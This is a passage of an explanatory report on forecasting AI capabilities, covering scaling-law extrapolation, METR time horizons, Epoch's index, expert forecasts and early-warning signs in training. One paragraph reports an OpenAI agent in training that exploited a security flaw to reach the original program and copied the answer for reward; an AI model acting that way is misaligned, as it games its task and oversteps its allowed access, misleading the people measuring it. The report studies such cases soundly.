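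Errors in the first step carry over into the second. For a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula and the later re-fit give losses that differ by more than the small gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, which went with a 7-point lead for Chinchilla on MMLU. A forecast could therefore be several points off even if the second curve were perfect.

The second curve adds its own errors, especially on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces these to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly by giving the right option a probability of 10% and the other three 5% each. A larger model gives the right option 30% but one wrong option 40%, so it gets the question wrong even though the right answer has become three times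 as likely. To predict the score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. The loss doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known successful forecasts when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In one, it used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The finished model's loss was very close to the prediction.

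Another forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer marks by running the model's code. Here OpenAI skipped the loss and went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and assumed that

average of −ln(pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is the training compute and α and k are constants. For example, if a small model passes each problem 1% of the time, −ln(pass rate) is 4.6. If that number halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the pass rate rises to 10%, then 32%, and then 56% at a thousand times the compute.

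OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and says it recorded its forecasts before training finished. GPT-4 came close to the forecast on most groups but did worse than expected on the easiest.

The method needs small models that can already do the task occasionally. Zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use a problem only if every small model in the fit solved it at least once in a large number of attempts. Predicting how much an existing ability will improve over a thousandfold increase in compute is impressive, but the method leaves out the problems that would most interest someone worried about new abilities. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish and released them together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether other forecasts failed.

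In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must decide whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. A person who risks $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision even if he wins. Among models before GPT-4, the larger ones did worse on this task, apparently because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that it would do worse than smaller models.

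### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie and colleagues checked how common such exceptions are by re-examining results for 46 tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a result. Models trained on different data have to be compared on the same text, since some text is easier to predict. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, the test of conversational questions, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. One likely reason is that RedPajama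 contains a lot of code, so a C4 model that predicts code equally well has to be stronger in general, and therefore also better at conversation.

Small differences in how researchers run a test can matter too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's. The two groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Gadre and colleagues found a trend but the second group did not, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

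The BoolQ case is a good reason not to treat 39% as the share of abilities that anyone could ever predict. Lourie and colleagues analyzed existing data from two projects, and they say only that these forecasts are unreliable "under current practice". They point out that neural networks were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned how. But for now, a developer who finds a smooth curve on one task can't assume that the next task will have one, or that the curve will stay smooth if the test changes.

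### The best score that post-training can reach

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training can raise a score a great deal without any change in pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. Nearly all the models were open, and the six benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

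Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to these results that 98% of models should fall on or below, whereas an ordinary curve would run through the middle of the scores. The fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, which pushes the curve up towards the best results. They avoided using the single best score at each level of compute because one odd result could then move the whole curve. The curve is S-shaped, so it can rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off.

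At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated attainable scores are 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions; 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark; and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

To see whether such estimates hold over time, the researchers split the models released up to March 2025 into four consecutive periods. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

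This is less precise than it sounds, because the 2 points refer to the share of models, not their scores. If 96% of new models fall under the curve instead of 98%, twice as many as expected score above it, and the figure doesn't measure how far above. The measure is also fairly lenient, since the curves were off by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6.

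The curve for mathematics kept moving upward. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Models with only pretraining score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so post-training has much more room to improve mathematics. A developer relying on the early curve would have badly underestimated what the same pretraining compute could later produce.

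The researchers tested these forecasts only where the old and new models used similar amounts of compute, so the tests don't show how well the curves predict larger models. A new method of training or post-training could also raise the best attainable score. Zhang and colleagues would notice this only after developers had released new models and too many of them had beaten the curve.

### Fine-tuning as an early test

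If every small model scores no better than chance on a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still got some information from small models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning, and training on more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

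The researchers described each model's score as flat until its loss falls below a threshold and as rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, E is the threshold, B is the flat score of models whose loss is still above E, and A is the slope of the rise once the loss is lower than E. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

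E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and C to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then reduced D to the few examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. For example, suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 250. If the threshold keeps falling by 0.1 each time the number of examples is divided by four, it will be about 1.6 with five examples.

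They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to saved copies of the model with 3 billion parameters and checked the result against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. The distance they could predict depended on the task:

| Test | What it measures | Increase in compute that the method could predict across |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 4.3 times |
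| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which is a wide margin. By the original Chinchilla formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters with a trillion tokens of data lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats, so a successful prediction could be wrong by roughly a factor of four in compute. Many of the errors were much smaller, but the margin is about as large as the best distances in the table.

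They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models. It might reveal something the model has already partly learned, or speed up learning that would otherwise happen later. Snell and colleagues suspect the method may work less well for AI agents, whose tasks combine many different skills. It also requires training examples, so to forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would have to collect examples of it and teach it to small models.

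### Forecasting the results of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training, and developers had no established formula for predicting its results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They found that a model's pass rate on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

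R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

- R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the highest pass rate this training method can reach.
- C is the compute used so far, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M at 4,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. The pass rate reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 16,000, 57% after 50,000 and 58.5% after 100,000.

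Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points in either direction.

Extrapolating a curve that has started to level off is fairly easy. In the example above, predicting no improvement between 50,000 and 100,000 hours would be wrong by only 1.5 points. Extrapolation may be more valuable for choosing between training methods early on. Some methods did better with little compute but had a lower ceiling, so a developer who compared only short runs would have chosen the wrong one. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%.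 The curve therefore predicts the results of only one method, and a better method can bring further gains.

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the collection used for training. Higher scores on these problems usually came with higher scores on other mathematics tests, but not always. When they used fewer problems for each update to the network, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising.

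The gap is larger for other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also forecast later results by fitting curves to the early part of training. The accuracy of these forecasts depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

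Another possible early test is to give a model many attempts at each problem before reinforcement learning and see which problems it solves at least once. Cheng and colleagues let models try each problem up to 1,024 times. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts before the mathematics training and solved 34% of the problems at least once. After training, the figures were 9.9% and 51%, so even a thousand attempts per problem before training had not revealed all the problems the trained model could solve. On mathematics tests, the more common result was that the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts.

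Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in Qwen's answers. For 12.7% of the trained model's answers, the strategy appeared in none of the earlier model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but 16 answers are too few to be sure. A model that uses a strategy 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 answers.

### Experiments with very small models

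The experiments that need the least compute use models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the network, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is the real problem with such tiny models, which many researchers had concluded were too erratic to be useful.

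Developers must choose settings for every training run, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. The researchers tried random combinations of settings at each model size and fit a formula for the loss to the best results. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no reliable pattern. A pattern became visible with 64 and accurate with 256. The choice of settings matters less for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

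With careful tuning, models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, which is about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and takes about 60 times the compute. For larger models, small differences between runs led to large differences in the forecast, mainly because estimates of the floor in the loss formula varied widely from one sample of runs to another.

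Lourie and colleagues used their method to test whether a transformer should rescale the numbers before or after each step. The field took nearly three years to settle on rescaling them before. The small experiments pointed to the same answer using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But the long-range forecast depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same floor. Rescaling before each step stays ahead if they do, but if each has its own floor, the fitted curves eventually cross and rescaling after each step does better.

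A developer can choose the better design in this way without predicting any particular ability. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right that architecture hardly affects test results at a given loss, a design that reaches every loss with less compute should also reach every ability with less compute. This doesn't work for comparing training data, because changing the data changes which abilities go with a given loss.

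### How far ahead each method reaches

| Method | What it needs | Longest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pass-rate forecast | Small models trained in the same way, and a task they sometimes succeed at | About 1,000 times the compute |
| Attainable scores | Thousands of test results, and estimates of each model's compute | About three months ahead, at similar compute |
| Fine-tuning | Saved copies of small models, and training examples of the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
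| Reinforcement learning curve | The early part of a run with the same method | 2 to 3 times the compute |
| Very small models | Hundreds of well-tuned runs | About 60 times the compute, for the loss only |

Training compute is growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a forecast across a 4.3-fold increase gives about a year's warning, and one across a 1.9-fold increase gives about five months. Better post-training could shorten both warning times. OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold increase, which would take more than four years at this rate, but could do so only because its small models already had some of the ability.

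None of these methods can predict a specific ability that nobody has thought to test. A loss forecast covers every kind of text, but it doesn't show which abilities a lower loss will bring. The other methods all start from a set of questions or problems, and fine-tuning also needs examples of good answers.

General improvement may be easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models on their six benchmarks, and only one of them rose clearly with pretraining compute. A forecaster could use that factor to predict that a larger model will be better at many things, probably including some that no benchmark covers yet. But a forecaster in 2019 could not have used it to predict that GPT-3 would pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt. They would have had to test small models with and without such examples and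 notice that the difference in performance grew with size.

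## Forecasting the most capable models from trends and expert judgement

A company can train small versions of its next model and extrapolate from them. Outsiders rarely can, so some plot the results of released models against their release dates and extend the line, and others ask experts what they expect.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend line of this kind comes from METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates for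 tasks without reliable times.

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rearranged as

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its success rate is 50%), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

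For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model's 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 49 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.77. On the same curve, it would complete a 29-hour task about 20% of the time.

A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. One of the method's main authors corrected that misreading in a January 2026 note for METR. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR bases its human times on somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded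 every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two forecasts from the same table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. It also gave three estimates of how long the best horizon takes to double, depending on which models the trend includes. If d is the doubling time in days, the forecast for one year later is 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes:

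| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest only because the trends start in different years. A long series is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but a short one may better reflect how developers train models now. The starting value is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The slow trend from the bottom of that interval gives 10 hours, and the fast trend from the top gives 211 hours.

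METR's tasks were too short to show which forecast for November 2026 was closer. None would take a person more than 30 hours, and in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even the lower forecast, 19 hours, was above that limit.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

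### How far to trust the horizons

Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and overstated the strongest models' horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. With Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours instead of 5.3, the slow and fast forecasts drop to about 18 and 85 hours.

The same analysis shows that a few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, even though its results would have been better. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then fall more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

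Leaving out METR's public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. The estimates of how long people need are also uncertain for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

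These errors affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the slope of the line stays the same.

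Changing the tasks can change the slope of the trend. When METR expanded its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models in the two trends were the same.

Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a more flexible curve to relate how long tasks take humans to how difficult they are for AI. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the fast trend since 2024, because METR put GPT-4o, a leading model that year, at about 6 minutes. A model passing through this easy range can seem to jump when its underlying ability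 has improved only a little.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

To combine many benchmarks into one index, Epoch AI borrows a method from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Epoch then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

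Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.1. A model with 150 points should score 50%, one with 160 points 73%, and one with 170 points 88%. As models approach 100%, further improvement barely changes their scores, and the index relies more on harder benchmarks. Epoch can therefore track progress for longer than it could with any single test, as long as people keep writing harder ones. However, the index covers only what benchmarks measure, and the size of a point depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

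By this measure, progress has been steady. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own*, 2026).

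A steady rise on the index can mean exponential growth in time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

### Jumps on some measures and not others

Epoch's index showed no jump in 2026, but other measures changed sharply. On ARC-AGI-3, the collection of unfamiliar games, the best score under the standard harness rose from less than 1% to 62.7% in about half a year.

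AI models' cyber capabilities also grew faster than expected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, then shortened that to 4.7 months. These rates imply growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. In May 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above both trends. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but anyone who had planned around the 8-month estimate would have had much less time to prepare than they expected.

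A forecast of how well models reason without writing out their steps, as they usually do before answering, failed even faster. *Think Fast* measured the time horizon of models that had to answer directly. From data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so the estimate is rough. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

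The index can stay on trend through changes like these because it averages over many abilities. A large gain in one ability moves it only a little, and slower progress in others can offset that. A broad index is therefore good for forecasting general progress but poor for predicting a particular danger, so a government worried about cyber attacks needs a trend specific to them.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

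Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and found a clearer change of pace using the company's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain too, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

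The result covers different models from Epoch's steady trend, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Epoch follows the best public model from any company, while METR followed one company and included its unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Including them also helps explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had recently published in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5.

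Other explanations would make the acceleration less significant. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff and experiments, so both claims could be true. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

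METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's conclusion deserves some weight because its staff saw the data, but even they were unsure how to interpret it. For forecasters, the most important point may be that the strongest models can be months ahead of any on a public chart.

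### From benchmarks to real work

All these trends rely on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Naam argues that the trends greatly overstate what AI can do in an actual job. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their researchers gave to AI agents. By his calculation, the agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

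Part of this gap was predictable. METR measures task lengths with people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can sometimes do the same work ten times faster. Exponential growth can also close a large gap quickly. A factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends predicted.

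OpenAI's agents improved faster on longer tasks. Between March and October, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can roughly reconcile the two. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the typical lengths of the two groups, a curve through OpenAI's figures gives these horizons:

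| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely moved, so OpenAI's agents became much better at hard tasks but not much more reliable on easy ones. The estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each month and extends the curve to tasks far shorter than either. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they assigned harder tasks as the models improved, the success rates would understate the progress.

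The type of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. Epoch AI also tried the leading models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

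Forecasters need separate track records for benchmark scores and for AI's usefulness, because someone can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### How expert forecasts have done

Expert panels have mostly been too cautious in forecasting benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its 2026 surveys forecast that models would score 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but models reached 33%. By May, models had also nearly reached the 80% time horizon that the panel had forecast for the end of the year. The institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

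People who work closely with these models made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The *AI 2027* scenario made the opposite error at first. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and describes AI taking over AI research and improving extremely fast. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace had continued, events the scenario placed two years away would have taken about three.

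By November 2026, the evidence on the scenario's accuracy was mixed. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam found that the original scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI could complete was more than 100 times too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

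On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the expected dates for general AI moved later even as models were beating the experts' benchmark forecasts. By July 2026 the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since forecasters may have learned that high test scores bring less practical ability than they once assumed. Unlike the benchmark forecasts, these dates can't be checked yet.

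### Why forecasters disagree about general AI

Forecasters disagree partly because they define general AI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The assumption matters because the experts gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that general AI existed.

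Metaculus defines general AI differently, as a system that can pass a long conversation test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, which the institute's definition leaves out, but a machine could pass all four tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their jobs. The "weakly general" version drops the robotics and uses easier tests.

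Kokotajlo's date is for an intelligence explosion, which begins when AI can do most AI research. That could happen before AI is better than people at most other jobs. The dates 2027, 2032 and 2050 are therefore answers to three different questions, and a forecaster could give all three without contradiction.

Besides using different definitions, forecasters disagree about whether gains on checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement, and about how much AI-assisted research will speed up progress before compute shortages or slow experiments limit it. Those who expect a strong feedback effect from AI-assisted research treat the acceleration at Anthropic as an early stage of it. Sceptics give more weight to the slow growth in reliability at OpenAI.

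People who agree about the direction can differ greatly about the timing. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for gradual progress and now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of an enormous disaster within six months. His 2018 argument allowed for very fast change, so the two views are compatible. Mother Jones calls such short timelines an outlier even among the people most worried about AI, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

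They also have different evidence. METR's researchers saw data that Anthropic removed from their report, and employees of AI companies know about models that the public does not. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. For now, how much outsiders should change their forecasts after reading the report depends largely on how much they trust METR's judgement.

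## Detecting a jump during training and testing

Employees of an AI company can study a new model months before it appears on any public chart, starting with the first checkpoints saved during training.

During pretraining, developers can follow the loss at every step and give each checkpoint short tests. A low score at this stage is hard to interpret, because a network that has only learned to continue text may do that instead of answering the question. Developers can also look inside the network for precursors of a jump. Once reinforcement learning begins, they can track success rates on each kind of task and read the model's written reasoning. After training, they can run longer tests, often with tools and expert help, and watch how the model behaves when colleagues use it and, after release, when customers do.

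Success rates alone can mislead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that had to recreate a program during training. The agent exploited a security flaw to access the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. On a chart of success rates, this would look like progress in programming, although the agent had shown skill at exploiting security flaws instead.

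### Timing an ability within one training run

Researchers have proposed many early-warning signs for abilities that appear abruptly. Howe (2026) says in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that nobody had scored them as forecasts. A useful sign has to appear early enough for somebody to act, and not appear in training runs where the ability never develops.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language in which passages often repeated. The ability being forecast was copying a repeated passage, which requires an induction head. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the growth of that earlier head as the precursor. The alarm went off when a measure of the earlier head's attention to the previous token reached 0.10. Howe counted copying as present once repetition improved the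 network's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks. An improvement of 2 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about seven.

Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. Runs with earlier alarms also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be an exact match in order). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but even with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight, its median warning was only 50 steps, when copying had already begun to appear.

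The high correlation makes the forecast sound more impressive than it is, because copying appeared at a similar point in every run. Someone who had seen a few runs could have guessed 6,500 steps each time and never been off by more than 900. The precursor still narrowed that range. Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and copying appeared within it in all 15 of the others.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. The precursor raised no alarm in any of them. Howe then designed a language to defeat it, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. The precursor head is therefore useful whether or not a network ever learns to copy. The precursor alone raised an alarm in all 10 runs where copying could not form. A combined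 alarm, which also required an early, partial improvement in copying at the same check, went off in none of them. In the 10 runs where copying did form, the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

A fixed delay of 975 steps doesn't apply to every training setup. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long. The alarm's relative timing was steadier. Across 80 runs, it typically came about 84% of the way to the ability, so a forecaster can estimate when the ability will appear by multiplying the alarm's step by about 1.19. After an alarm at step 10,000, the ability would be expected around step 11,900, with a window from 11,100 to 13,600. Howe set the window's proportions in advance and tested them on five new runs with a different learning rate, and the ability appeared within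 the window in all five.

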